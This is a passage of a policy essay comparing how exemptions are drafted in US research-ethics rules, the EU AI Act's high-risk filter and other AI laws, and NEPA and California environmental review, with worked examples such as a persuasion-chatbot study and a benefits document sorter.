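None of these requires a reviewer to decide whether disclosure would hurt anyone. This makes the category easier to apply but produces some odd results. For example, a researcher who asks named patients about their sexually transmitted infections would normally need limited IRB review, while one who copies the same facts and names from hospital records under HIPAA would not.

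The agencies argued that HIPAA already protects the records, in some cases by requiring the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a board, and that a second set of rules would be burdensome and confusing. Critics replied that HIPAA was never intended to replace ethical review of research.

The agencies reasoned that IRB review would not reduce the risk for public data. This is convincing for a single dataset that anyone can already read, but less so if a researcher combines several public datasets and infers something private that none of them contains. The ban on re-identification applies only to the second situation in the list.

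### What changed between 1981 and 2018

The National Academies' *Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language* sets out early versions of the survey exemption side by side. A 1979 proposal would have exempted surveys if participants "cannot be reasonably identified" or if the research avoided "sensitive topics". According to HHS (1981), most people who commented on the second phrase expected readers to interpret it in different ways. The department therefore listed specific harms, such as criminal liability and damage to employability. It also deleted "reasonably" from the identifiability test because opinions about the word varied.

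Some commenters suggested a general principle instead of a list, which would exempt all research on legally competent people that involved no deceit, intrusion or withholding of resources they normally received. HHS saw merit in the idea but worried that it would exempt risky research that nobody had thought of. A list is more likely to leave out harmless research, so HHS added a power to waive the rules for studies covered by mistake.

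The final 1981 rule had five categories. HHS wanted to reduce paperwork and let IRBs concentrate on riskier studies, and it said there was no evidence that past surveys had harmed anyone. Under this rule, a survey needed review only if all of the following were true:

- The records identified the participants.
- Disclosure "could reasonably" cause one of the listed harms.
- The questions dealt with "sensitive aspects" of the participants' own behaviour, such as drug use.

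In 1991, the government dropped the third condition and added damage to reputation to the list of harms. Both changes narrowed the exemption. A survey that recorded workers' names and their criticisms of their employer would probably have been exempt in 1981, because criticism isn't obviously "sensitive" behaviour, but would probably have needed review from 1991. By then the list of exemptions had six categories and also covered food tasting and studies of public benefit programmes.

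The 2018 version mostly widened the exemptions, again to free IRBs for riskier work. It introduced limited IRB review and an exemption for benign interventions, and it removed the requirement that reused data already exist when the researcher proposes the study. But it dropped an exemption for surveys of public officials, and it tightened category 1 because some teaching experiments might take time away from the normal curriculum.

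The test of identifiability also changed. Since 2018 it has been whether anyone can "readily" ascertain a participant's identity, which puts a word that requires judgement back where HHS deleted one in 1981. The qualifier is sensible because someone with enough time and data can identify people in many supposedly anonymous datasets, so an absolute test might exempt very little.

### How consistently reviewers apply the categories

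IRBs have reached different decisions about the same study. *Medical students as human subjects in educational research* (Sarpel, Hopkins and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of online surgery lessons at seven American medical schools. Two boards exempted the trial, four gave it expedited review and one gave it full review. The paper also cites an earlier study of medical students that went to six boards, four of which chose expedited review and two full review.

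*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) found more agreement. Nurses at 14 hospitals recorded operational failures during their shifts, and the study received expedited review at 12 hospitals and full review at two. But the organisers had given every hospital a template based on an application that had already passed expedited review in Texas, and one hospital accepted the Texas approval. The nurses also reported the failures anonymously, so the survey exemption might have covered the study and made review unnecessary, yet no board used it.

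Boards treat the same low-risk study differently, but the wording of the categories may not be the main reason. Institutions can choose to review exempt research, so some of these boards may have been following local policy. Both papers also predate the 2018 categories, so they provide no evidence of how consistently reviewers apply "benign".

### A chatbot that tries to change opinions

Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 adults online. Each talks for 20 minutes to a chatbot that argues against an opinion they hold, and answers a survey before the conversation, just afterwards and a month later. They know they are talking to an AI system that will try to persuade them. The researcher doesn't record their names.

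The study can't use category 2, because it adds an intervention, the chatbot's arguments, to the survey. It does meet the easily checked conditions of category 3. The participants are adults who agreed in advance, they give written answers, and the conversation takes place on one day. The survey a month later doesn't disqualify it, because the committee's time limit applies only to the intervention.

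Privacy is less clear, because a participant might mention an employer and a home town during the conversation, and reviewers could disagree about whether this makes the person "readily" identifiable. If it does, and the opinions could damage someone's reputation, the study needs limited IRB review. But the reviewer would examine only how the researcher protects the transcripts, and would have no duty to consider whether the persuasion might do harm.

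The hardest condition is "significant adverse lasting impact". The researcher is running the final survey to find out whether the impact lasts, so the remaining question is whether it would be adverse, which depends on the opinion. The table compares three versions of the study.

| Version | Checkable limits | Judgement words |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, arguing that schools should start later | Passes | Almost certainly benign |
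| 20 minutes, arguing that vaccines do more harm than good | Passes | Probably not benign, but reviewers could disagree |
| 10 minutes a day for two weeks, arguing that schools should start later | Fails, because it lasts more than one day | Probably benign |

If the category had only checkable limits, the vaccine study would be wrongly exempted and the two-week study would be reviewed needlessly. Adding words that call for judgement could correct both errors, but only if reviewers agreed about the risk. One reviewer might argue that a single conversation changes few minds and that the researcher can correct the false claims afterwards. Another might answer that if even 2% of participants were persuaded and skipped a vaccine, the study would have put 20 people at risk.

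A drafter could try to replace this judgement with another checkable limit, such as a ban on trying to change people's medical decisions. The ban would cover the vaccine study, but it would also require review of a chatbot that encouraged vaccination. A researcher could avoid the ban by having a chatbot argue that drug companies hide evidence, without mentioning any medical decision.

The rule on deception has a similar gap. A study in which the researcher told participants that the chatbot was a person would be exempt only if they had agreed beforehand to some deception about the study's nature or purpose. If the chatbot gave them invented statistics about vaccines, the deception would be about vaccines rather than the study, and the rule's wording doesn't clearly cover that.

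The best approach is probably to keep both the time limit and the word "benign", and to publish more examples of how cases are decided. The time limit is easy to enforce, and "benign" gives a reviewer grounds to stop the vaccine study. None of the committee's nine examples involves persuasion, so adding a few that do would help reviewers apply "benign" more consistently.

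## How AI laws define their exemptions

The four conditions in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act define exemptions by the part an AI system plays in a decision about someone, rather than by anything like an acreage limit or a list of survey methods. Software that converts 500 CVs into one file format and software that ranks the 500 applicants are both recruitment tools, but the conditions are meant to exempt only the first.

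A system on the high-risk list can escape if its provider intends it to do any one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

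The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change these conditions, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The wording is so general that the Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed the deadline, saying it wanted to take in more feedback, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). It published a draft on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July, a month longer than planned, and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

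As of 5 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a final version. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the Commission keeps its promise, providers will have the final text about eleven months before the duties for listed uses begin.

### A narrow procedural task

The Act's preamble gives three examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and spotting duplicates. The European Commission reads the condition as covering systems that categorise data or change its format. A system does not qualify if it makes a value judgement that matters to the decision.

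A university could therefore use the filter for a system that sorts applications by the level of study applied for, but not for one that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" or scores them, because the labels or scores would influence whoever read the file.

In the draft's clearest pair of examples, an AI system is exempt if it only writes the text of a job description from tasks and required qualifications that a recruiter supplies. It is high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself from a rough description of the job, because the qualifications affect who can get the job. The two products could run on the same language model and look almost identical on screen. A provider might make the exempt product high-risk by adding a button that suggests requirements.

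The Commission would also exempt a system that calculates a student's average grade from marks and weights, which the teacher then uses in the final evaluation. This exemption is harder to explain by influence alone, because the average may well settle the grade. But the system has no discretion, since anyone who applied the same weights would get the same answer. In practice, the Commission seems to consider whether a system exercises judgement as well as whether its output affects anyone.

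### Improving a completed human activity

The second condition requires the AI system to improve the result of an activity that a person has already finished. The Commission says legislators deliberately chose the word "improve" over "review". The system may refine or check the work, but it may not produce a materially different result or change the legal or economic position of the people affected.

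A consultancy's writing assistant qualifies for the exemption because managers decide whom to promote, write their reasons and assign ratings before using it. The assistant then tidies the language and flags wording that may be biased, and the manager checks the revised text. A system that examined a manager's decision and proposed a substantially different one would not qualify.

One of the Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with this. A proctor watching an online test suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports whether they are consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt this system as an improvement to a completed human activity.

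But the proctor has completed very little, and a report that contradicted the suspicion would reverse the proctor's view. The system may also be profiling the student, which would rule out the filter. The same draft classifies a system that flags possible fraud in benefit applications as high-risk, even though a case handler investigates every flag. The main difference seems to be that the proctor had a suspicion before the system was used. If the example stays in the final guidelines, providers could try to exempt many evaluation tools by having someone record a first impression before running them.

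### Detecting decision patterns

The third condition allows an AI system a larger role, because its output may lead someone to change a decision. The Commission sets three limits. The human assessment must be complete. The system may compare a decision with earlier ones, but it may not infer criteria from them and propose a new assessment. A person must review any discrepancy by re-examining the evidence behind the original decision before changing the result. The system should provide information about the discrepancy, because a flag alone isn't enough for that review.

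A school could use the filter for a system that tracks how its teachers grade. Suppose a teacher has always given high marks for a certain assignment and suddenly gives low marks to a group of students who completed it in the same way. The system flags the change, and a human assessor checks whether there was a good reason. A system that learned from past grades what earns a high mark and then proposed a corrected mark for each student would break the second limit.

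None of the limits requires the earlier decisions to have been good. If a school has marked one group of students too harshly for years, the system will flag a new teacher who marks them fairly as the anomaly. A conscientious reviewer should notice this, but the system will have directed attention to the wrong teacher.

### A preparatory task

A preparatory task must come before the assessment, whereas a narrow procedural task can also happen during it. The preamble's examples of preparatory tasks are indexing, searching, processing and linking files. The Commission considers the task's role in the process and how close it is to the final decision. General background for an official can count as preparation, but a recommendation or evaluation of the particular case cannot.

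Three tools for officials who decide on public benefits show where the Commission draws the line:

| What the tool does | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Points the official to relevant laws and internal guidelines | Exempt |
| Answers factual questions about the application, such as the applicant's age | Exempt, if the official must review the information |
| Answers legal questions about this applicant's case | High-risk |

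The distinction is sensible, but a provider of a general chatbot would struggle to maintain it. An official who has been asking about the regulations can go on to ask whether a particular applicant qualifies, and the provider would probably have to stop the chatbot from answering that question.

The European Commission says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to make them unintended if the provider's marketing or examples promote them. The Commission will also treat high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude them.

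The draft does not clearly separate preparatory tasks from procedural ones. It describes a tool that organises CVs as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, and it places several benefits tools under both. The outcome is the same because either condition is enough for an exemption. But providers have to state in writing which condition they rely on and why, so the final version should be clearer.

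### Reading the conditions narrowly

The Commission says that providers must interpret all four conditions narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. This matters most in borderline cases, such as a tool that searches professional websites for people who match a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist. The Commission classes this tool as high-risk because it affects who gets considered, although a provider could argue that the recruiter made all the judgements and the tool only searched, which the preamble gives as an example of preparation.

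A narrow reading will cause some needless reviews, but it leaves providers less room to settle doubtful cases in their own favour.

### What a human reviewer changes

According to the European Commission, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk class by having a person approve its recommendations. A system is listed as high-risk because of its intended purpose, which human review doesn't change. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight were enough to remove a system from the class, a provider that complied with this requirement would no longer be subject to it.

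A tool that ranks job applicants remains high-risk even if recruiters can override every ranking. A system that advises whether to send an application for healthcare to an outside body for in-depth examination also remains high-risk, even though a case handler makes the decision.

Human involvement can still help show what kind of task a system performs. The Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It would also exempt a system that transcribes and summarises an interview with an applicant, if the official was present and can check the summary.

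These exemptions depend on checks that busy officials may skip. Suppose a system summarises 10,000 medical files and leaves out a decisive fact in 100 of them (1%). If officials catch 80% of these omissions, 20 applicants get a decision based on a faulty summary. If officials come to trust the system and catch only 20%, 80 applicants do. The provider classifies the system before anyone knows how many omissions officials will catch.

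NEPA guidance deals with a similar problem by telling agencies to write a necessary precaution into the exclusion itself. Under the AI Act, the provider doesn't control whether the precaution is taken. Once the filter applies, neither the provider nor the organisation using the system has the Act's high-risk duties, so those rules don't require the organisation to make its officials read the reports. Other laws may require it, but the exemption doesn't depend on whether they do.

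### No separate test of risk

Article 6(3) first exempts systems that do not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, then states that this "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". A cautious lawyer could read this as two requirements, under which a provider must meet a condition and also show that the risk is low. The Commission reads it as a single requirement, so a system that meets a condition may count as low-risk even if some risks remain, and there is "no separate or independent assessment" of whether it could do harm.

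The words "shall apply" support the Commission's reading, which is also more practical. It would be hard for anyone to check a provider's own opinion that its product is safe, but an inspector can at least compare the product with a description of a task. If every provider passed the extra test, it would add paperwork but little protection.

The Act's exemption for low-risk systems does not require anyone to measure risk. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but neither appears in the four conditions for exemption. The Commission would exempt systems that translate benefit applications because it considers translation unavoidable but not decisive. If such a system turned "I cannot work" into "I am not working", the error could easily decide the case. A system that made this mistake once in 100,000 applications and one that made it once in 50 would both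 be exempt.

To add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission has to consider eleven factors under Article 7, including how reversible the outcome is, whether the people affected can opt out, and whether they are in a vulnerable position. A provider that applies the filter doesn't have to consider any of these factors.

The Commission softens its position by saying that the conditions must be read in light of the opening words of Article 6(3), which refer to systems that don't materially influence decisions. A provider therefore cannot rely on a dictionary definition of "preparatory". This reading limits how much influence an exempt system can have, but it does less to address systems that normally have little influence but occasionally cause serious harm through an unnoticed mistake.

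The July 2026 amendments treat AI in regulated products differently. Under a new Article 6(1a), a system used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Legislators could have added a similar clause to the filter. It would have covered the most dangerous translation systems, but providers would have had to estimate the consequences of failure.

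### Size of the company

Other AI rules base their limits on features that are easier to check. Some of these limits define a law's scope, so legislators may have chosen them without finding that the excluded activity was low-risk.

In its original 2024 form, Colorado's AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205) based one exemption partly on company size. The Act, which legislators postponed in 2025 before it took effect, covered systems that played a substantial part in consequential decisions such as hiring and lending. An organisation using such a system did not need its own risk-management programme or impact assessment if it had fewer than 50 full-time employees, did not train the system on its own data, kept to the uses that the developer had disclosed, and gave consumers access to the developer's impact assessment.

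Headcount is easy to check from payroll records but is a poor measure of harm. A letting agency with 20 employees could use an AI system to screen 50,000 prospective tenants a year. The better argument for exempting small firms is that they can't afford as much paperwork. Colorado's extra conditions made the exemption safer, because a small firm that used a product as sold could rely partly on the developer's assessment. Firms could stay under the employee limit by using contractors or dividing themselves into several companies, but both options have drawbacks.

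The same 2024 Colorado text borrowed two of the EU's conditions for exemption, one for narrow procedural tasks and one for detecting decision patterns. It also exempted a list of ordinary technologies, such as calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. This test of a technology's effect on the decision resembles the clause that the EU later added for products.

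Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system's classification doesn't depend on the size of the company, so a two-person start-up's tool for ranking job applicants is as high-risk as a multinational's. The text in Osborne Clarke's copy does define small firms and includes support for them.

### Training compute

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider of such a model takes on extra duties, such as testing for systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Providers of models trained with less computation are normally exempt from these duties, although the Commission can still impose them by designating a model.

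For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

That is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the extra duties would apply.

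Developers can calculate training compute before training starts, which makes it an unusually convenient measure for regulators. Compute is a reasonable guide to capability among models built in the same way at about the same time. It becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. A developer can also stay under a compute threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one.

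A compute threshold doesn't account for how people use a model. A small model that rejects job applicants can harm them directly, so the threshold would be a poor substitute for the list of high-risk uses. The threshold makes more sense for dangers that depend on a model's general capability.

### Open-source release

Under Article 2(12), the AI Act doesn't apply to systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover systems that are put on the market or into service as high-risk systems, or that fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. The Act therefore still applies to an open-source tool put on the market for ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

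A regulator can check a licence in minutes, but it is less obvious whether openness makes a system safer. Outsiders can inspect an open system and find its faults, but the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The EU largely avoids this question because its open-source exemption doesn't cover the uses that concern it most. Companies therefore also have little reason to choose an open licence just to escape the high-risk rules.

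The open-source exemption may undercut the filter's documentation requirement. A provider that relies on the filter has decided that its system isn't high-risk, and Article 6(4) requires it to document that decision. If the system is also open-source, Article 2(12) appears to exempt it from the whole Act, including that requirement. Read literally, the Act would let a provider avoid justifying its decision by assuming the decision was correct. Courts would probably resist this reading, but the text doesn't clearly exclude it.

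### Research and military purposes

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Excluding real-world testing from the exemption matches risk fairly well, because a system that stays in the laboratory reaches few people. The "sole purpose" condition matches it less well. The chatbot in the earlier example, which argues against people's opinions, could fall outside the AI Act if a researcher built it only for that experiment, whether it argued about school hours or vaccines. Under the Common Rule, an exemption would at least depend on whether the intervention was benign.

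The boundary is also unclear to the companies that rely on it. A drug company that uses a model to choose promising molecules is doing research, but it hopes to sell the result. According to the European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, stakeholders have asked how the research exemptions apply to pre-clinical work and to the development of medicines and medical devices, and the Commission has promised to give the question priority. Until the Commission answers it, companies have an incentive to describe product development as science.

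Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private firm runs them. The exemption has almost nothing to do with low risk, since it can cover a targeting system that could kill people. The same article leaves national security to the member states, which explains the exemption better than any judgement about safety.

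The word "exclusively" provides some protection. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to a city's traffic department, the civilian use remains covered. But a government that wants to avoid the rules can claim national security, and outsiders will often be unable to check the claim because the evidence is secret.

### Government use

Memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, applies to federal agencies' own use of AI and excludes national security systems. It reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" uses, where an AI output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. For these uses, agencies must test the system before deploying it, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards.

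The memorandum lists purposes presumed to be high-impact, including certain uses in hiring, law enforcement and decisions about federal benefits. An agency can still determine that a particular use on the list doesn't meet the definition. The EU similarly combines a high-risk list with a filter, but a provider in the EU only has to match its product to one of four kinds of task, while the American agency has to consider what the output does in the case at hand. The American approach should track risk better, but it requires more work for each case.

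The weak point of the American rule is the term "principal basis". Suppose an agency gives an AI score one-third of the weight in a hiring decision and divides the rest between an interview and a written test. The score materially influences who gets the job, which would count against an exemption in Europe, but an American agency could argue that it isn't a principal basis for the decision. An agency could also reduce the score's official weight while its staff kept relying on it.

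The memorandum covers only federal agencies because those are the bodies the budget office has authority over. It is easy to establish whether a user is a federal agency, but the limit leaves out private employers, who can do the same harm with the same software.

### Comparing the features

The table rates each feature on the three properties that matter most to someone drafting an exemption. Nobody has measured these properties, so the ratings are judgements based on the wording of the rules and the examples above.

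| Feature | Rule | Tracks risk | Cost of checking | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role in a decision | AI Act, Article 6(3) | Fairly well, but ignores error rates and severity | High | Fairly easy, by redescribing the task |
| Company size | Colorado's 2024 text | Poorly | Low | Moderate |
| Training compute | AI Act, Article 51 | Moderately for capability, poorly for use | Low for the developer, higher for outsiders | Moderate |
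| Open-source release | AI Act, Article 2(12) | Poorly alone, better with its exceptions | Low | Easy, but with little to gain for high-risk uses |
| Research purpose | AI Act, Article 2(6) and (8) | Moderately before real-world testing | Moderate | Fairly easy |
| Military purpose | AI Act, Article 2(3) | Hardly at all | High, because of secrecy | Easy for governments |
| Government use and effect on rights or safety | M-25-21 | Well within government | Low for the user, high for the effect | Moderate, through "principal basis" |

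The features that are easiest to check mostly describe the company or the model, while harm depends more on how people use the system. A rule can combine criteria of both kinds, for example by exempting small firms only for systems that don't rank or score people. An inspector could then settle many cases by checking the payroll, and would need to examine the product only when a small firm claimed the exemption.

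## Conditions that cancel an exemption

Rule-makers judge a category by its typical case, and some cases aren't typical. Repairing a mile of footpath usually does little harm, but one mile might run past the last nesting site of a rare bird. An override requires review for that mile and keeps the exemption for the others.

A single list of overrides can apply to every exempt category. This helps because the danger often comes from the place or the people involved rather than the activity. Without the list, a drafter who wanted to word each category so that no harmful case fits would have to repeat the same warnings about wetlands and historic buildings in hundreds of categories.

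### NEPA's extraordinary circumstances

Federal agencies call NEPA's overrides "extraordinary circumstances", and each agency writes its own list. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) contain nine, which cover projects that may:

- have significant impacts on public health or safety
- have significant impacts on places such as parks, wetlands, floodplains and major drinking-water aquifers
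- have highly uncertain and potentially significant environmental effects, or involve unknown risks
- set a precedent for future actions with potentially significant effects
- relate directly to other actions with potentially significant effects
- have significant impacts on historic properties
- have significant impacts on endangered or threatened species
- significantly limit religious access to Indian sacred sites on federal land, or damage those sites
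- contribute to the spread of invasive species

Most of these conditions include the word "significant", which makes them partly circular. If a national park wants to replace a drain that empties into a wetland, an official must judge whether the work may significantly affect the wetland before deciding whether anyone should study those effects. A condition such as "within 100 metres of a wetland" would be much easier to apply, but it would send many harmless repairs to review.

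*Departmental Extraordinary Circumstances* (2019), from the Department of the Interior's surface-mining office (OSMRE), reproduces an earlier version of the list with twelve conditions. The department removed three of them in July 2025 and confirmed the change in February 2026.

One condition covered "highly controversial" environmental effects and unresolved conflicts over alternative uses of resources. The department said people often misread it as covering any controversial project, and that the condition on uncertain effects was enough. That misreading is a good reason to drop the word "controversial", since opponents shouldn't be able to trigger a review just by objecting. But the condition on uncertain effects doesn't obviously cover a dispute over who gets a scarce water supply, because both sides may agree about the effects.

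Another condition cancelled the exemption for projects that might break an environmental law. The department argued that officials should consider legality when they decide whether to approve a project, but that it has no bearing on whether the project's effects are significant. The second claim seems too strong, because a project that would exceed a pollution limit is more likely than most to do significant harm.

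The last condition came from a 1994 executive order on environmental justice for minority and low-income populations, which a January 2025 order rescinded. The rescission meant the department no longer had to keep the condition, but it isn't evidence that the condition was unnecessary.

### When an extraordinary circumstance is present

In its April 2026 guidance, the Council on Environmental Quality says an extraordinary circumstance doesn't by itself prevent an agency from using an exclusion, unless the agency's own procedures provide otherwise. The agency can go ahead if it decides the project is still unlikely to have significant adverse effects, or if it changes the project to avoid them. It should briefly document its reasons. In the drain example, an official could move the outlet away from the wetland, write a short note explaining the decision and use the exclusion.

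The council had already moved in this direction in its 2020 regulations, which let agencies keep an exclusion if something reduced the impact enough to avoid significant effects. The standard has also changed from whether a normally excluded action "may" have a significant effect, in the 1978 regulations, to whether it is "likely" to have one, in the 2026 guidance. If the new drain had a one-in-five chance of drying out the wetland, the agency would have had good reason to review it under the old wording, but could argue under the new wording that significant harm was unlikely.

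The Department of the Interior has a stricter rule. If a project meets any of the nine conditions, "further analysis and environmental documents must be prepared". OSMRE's handbook contains the same sentence, which was still in force in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Actions categorically excluded from further NEPA review*. The rule differs from the council's approach less than it appears to, because an official who concludes that the drain can't significantly affect the wetland has also concluded that the condition isn't met.

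The department's rule also has a gap. An official who relies on another agency's decision to exclude substantially the same action doesn't have to check the action against the nine conditions in the usual way. If the first agency has a looser override, the department's stricter one may never be applied. The council is more careful, and tells later agencies not to rely on an earlier decision if their own would involve impacts or extraordinary circumstances that the first agency didn't account for.

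Congress can also create an exclusion with no override. The Congressional Research Service warns that agencies may then have to use the exclusion even where they can foresee significant harm. This is an issue in the dispute over oil and gas exclusions. In 2010 the council encouraged agencies to apply their own extraordinary circumstances when a statute didn't mention any, and the Forest Service does this for two livestock grazing exclusions. But the Congressional Research Service says agencies generally lack the authority to add such conditions unless a statute grants it.

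### California's exceptions

California has its own environmental review law, the California Environmental Quality Act, which also covers private projects that need a permit. A state official lists the exempt classes, and six exceptions can cancel them. A concurring opinion in the Supreme Court of California's *Berkeley Hillside Preservation v. City of Berkeley* (2015) describes all six:

- The project is in a particularly sensitive environment.
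- Successive projects of the same type in the same place would have a significant combined impact.
- There is a reasonable possibility of a significant effect "due to unusual circumstances".
- The project may damage scenic resources along a state scenic highway.
- The site contains hazardous waste.
- The project may harm a historical resource.

The exception for unusual circumstances is the least specific, and lower courts had disagreed about how to apply it. The Berkeley case began with an application to build a 6,478-square-foot house with a ten-car garage on a steep, wooded lot. The city relied on the exemptions for single houses and for building on vacant or reused urban land.

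Some residents objected that the house was unusually large. They produced evidence that only 17 of Berkeley's more than 17,000 single-family homes exceeded 6,000 square feet, while the city's planning director counted 68 "dwellings" above that size. An engineer, Lawrence Karp, also warned that earth piled on the slope could shift in an earthquake. The applicants' engineer replied that Karp had misread the plans and that the project included no such work.

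The Court of Appeal held that a possible significant effect was itself an unusual circumstance, and ordered a full environmental report. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a project needs no review, even without an exemption, if there is no substantial evidence that it may have a significant effect. If such evidence always cancelled an exemption, the exemptions would cover only projects that didn't need them.

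### The two-step test

The court divided the exception into two questions with different standards of proof.

1. **Are there unusual circumstances?** The city weighs all the evidence and makes a finding of fact. A judge must accept the finding if any substantial evidence supports it, even if the opposite finding would be equally reasonable. Opponents can point to a feature such as size or location that sets the project apart from others in its class, and the city may compare the project with its neighbours.
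2. **Is there a reasonable possibility that those circumstances will cause a significant effect?** The city doesn't weigh the evidence here. If substantial evidence supports a "fair argument" that there may be a significant effect, the exemption is lost, even if other experts disagree.

Opponents can also satisfy both steps at once with convincing evidence that the project *will* have a significant effect.

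Suppose two qualified engineers disagree about whether a new house might cause a landslide. If the city reasonably finds that the house and its site are ordinary, the house stays exempt. If the city finds that the house is unusual, one engineer's well-supported warning is enough to require review. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the city finds the house unusual, and that is the decision where it has the most discretion.

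Justice Goodwin Liu agreed that the case should go back to the lower court but thought the test "unnecessarily complicated". In his view, if a project may have a significant effect even though its class normally doesn't, something about it must be unusual. He argued that exemptions would still be useful under this reading, because a city using one would avoid an initial study and a public comment period, and opponents would still have to produce the evidence.

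Liu's reading would subject more harmful projects to review, but an expert's warning doesn't necessarily show that a project differs from others in its class. An engineer who believed that any hillside house might slide could cancel the exemption for all of them. The majority's test prevents this, but it relies on the city to recognise an unusual project.

The court also ruled that Karp's opinion couldn't count where it relied on earthworks that weren't in the approved plans. The Court of Appeal later upheld the city's exemption.

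### Children and prisoners in research

Some exemptions in the Common Rule depend on who takes part. In studies of children, category 2 covers educational tests and observation of public behaviour that the researchers don't join in, but not surveys or interviews. Researchers also can't use limited IRB review to keep a category 2 study of children exempt. Category 3, on benign interventions, is open only to adults. The other six categories can still apply to children. A researcher could compare two ordinary ways of teaching fractions to ten-year-olds without IRB review, but would need review to interview the same children about bullying.

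This restriction makes sense because the survey exemption relies partly on people's ability to refuse. A ten-year-old may not feel able to refuse an adult, or understand what could happen if the answers became public.

No exempt category can apply to a study that sets out to recruit prisoners. Prisoners may find it hard to refuse to take part, for example because they fear that refusing will affect their parole. Since the 2018 revision of the rule, a study of a broader population can be exempt if it includes prisoners only incidentally. For example, a survey of 5,000 hospital patients could be exempt even if three of them turn out to be in custody.

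These overrides require very little judgement, because an investigator only needs to know who the participants are. They cause some needless reviews, such as the review of an anonymous survey that asks 16-year-olds about their favourite music. They also miss adults in a similar position, such as employees whose manager has asked them to take part.

### The AI Act's bar on profiling

Profiling rules out the Article 6(3) filter even if a system meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, and the European Commission's draft guidelines divide it into three elements:

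- The processing is automated.
- It uses personal data.
- Its purpose is to evaluate personal aspects of a human being, such as health, reliability, behaviour or performance at work.

Processing counts as profiling only if it meets all three conditions. AI systems always meet the first, so in practice a provider has to consider only the other two. The Commission says that an evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement. Grouping people by age is therefore not necessarily profiling, but using their ages to predict who will repay a loan is.

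In one of the Commission's examples, a customs system uses details such as the container number, route and payment method to estimate the risk that goods entering the EU break the rules. The Commission doesn't consider this profiling, because the system assesses goods rather than people. This reasoning is convincing for a large shipping company but less so for a sole trader. If the system used the trader's past shipments, its score might be hard to distinguish from a judgement about the trader's reliability.

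In another example, a system looks for departures from a company's earlier recruitment decisions and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. It could otherwise qualify for the filter as a system that detects decision patterns, but the Commission says the bar applies because the system profiles the recruiters, even though it doesn't profile the job applicants.

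This reading could undermine the condition on decision patterns. That condition is meant to exempt a system that checks a teacher's grading for anomalies, but even such a system comes close to evaluating the teacher's performance at work. The Commission tries to separate the two by exempting a tool that checks the quality of past benefit decisions, provided that it doesn't evaluate staff performance. But a report that one official rejects twice as many claims as colleagues gives a manager information about both the decisions and the official.

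The AI Act automatically denies the exemption to systems that profile people, even if the profiling is harmless. Suppose a tool puts CVs into a standard format and also predicts which language each applicant would prefer for letters. The formatting alone would be exempt, but the prediction probably makes the tool high-risk, because the definition of profiling covers personal preferences. NEPA's override is discretionary under the Council on Environmental Quality's guidance, so an official could decide that such a harmless feature didn't matter. The case for an automatic override is stronger under the AI Act, because the company selling the system would otherwise judge whether its own profiling was harmless.

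### A document sorter under both designs

Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to sort the documents in benefit claims into folders for identity papers, payslips and medical letters. The system qualifies for the filter because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider then adds a feature that labels some applicants "unreliable", based on late forms and inconsistencies in their earlier claims.

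The system becomes high-risk under the AI Act because it uses personal data to judge people's reliability, which is profiling. The provider can't avoid this result by showing that the labels are accurate or that officials rarely look at them. Without the bar on exempting profiling systems, the system would probably still lose the exemption, because labelling applicants isn't a narrow procedural task, but the provider would have more room to argue.

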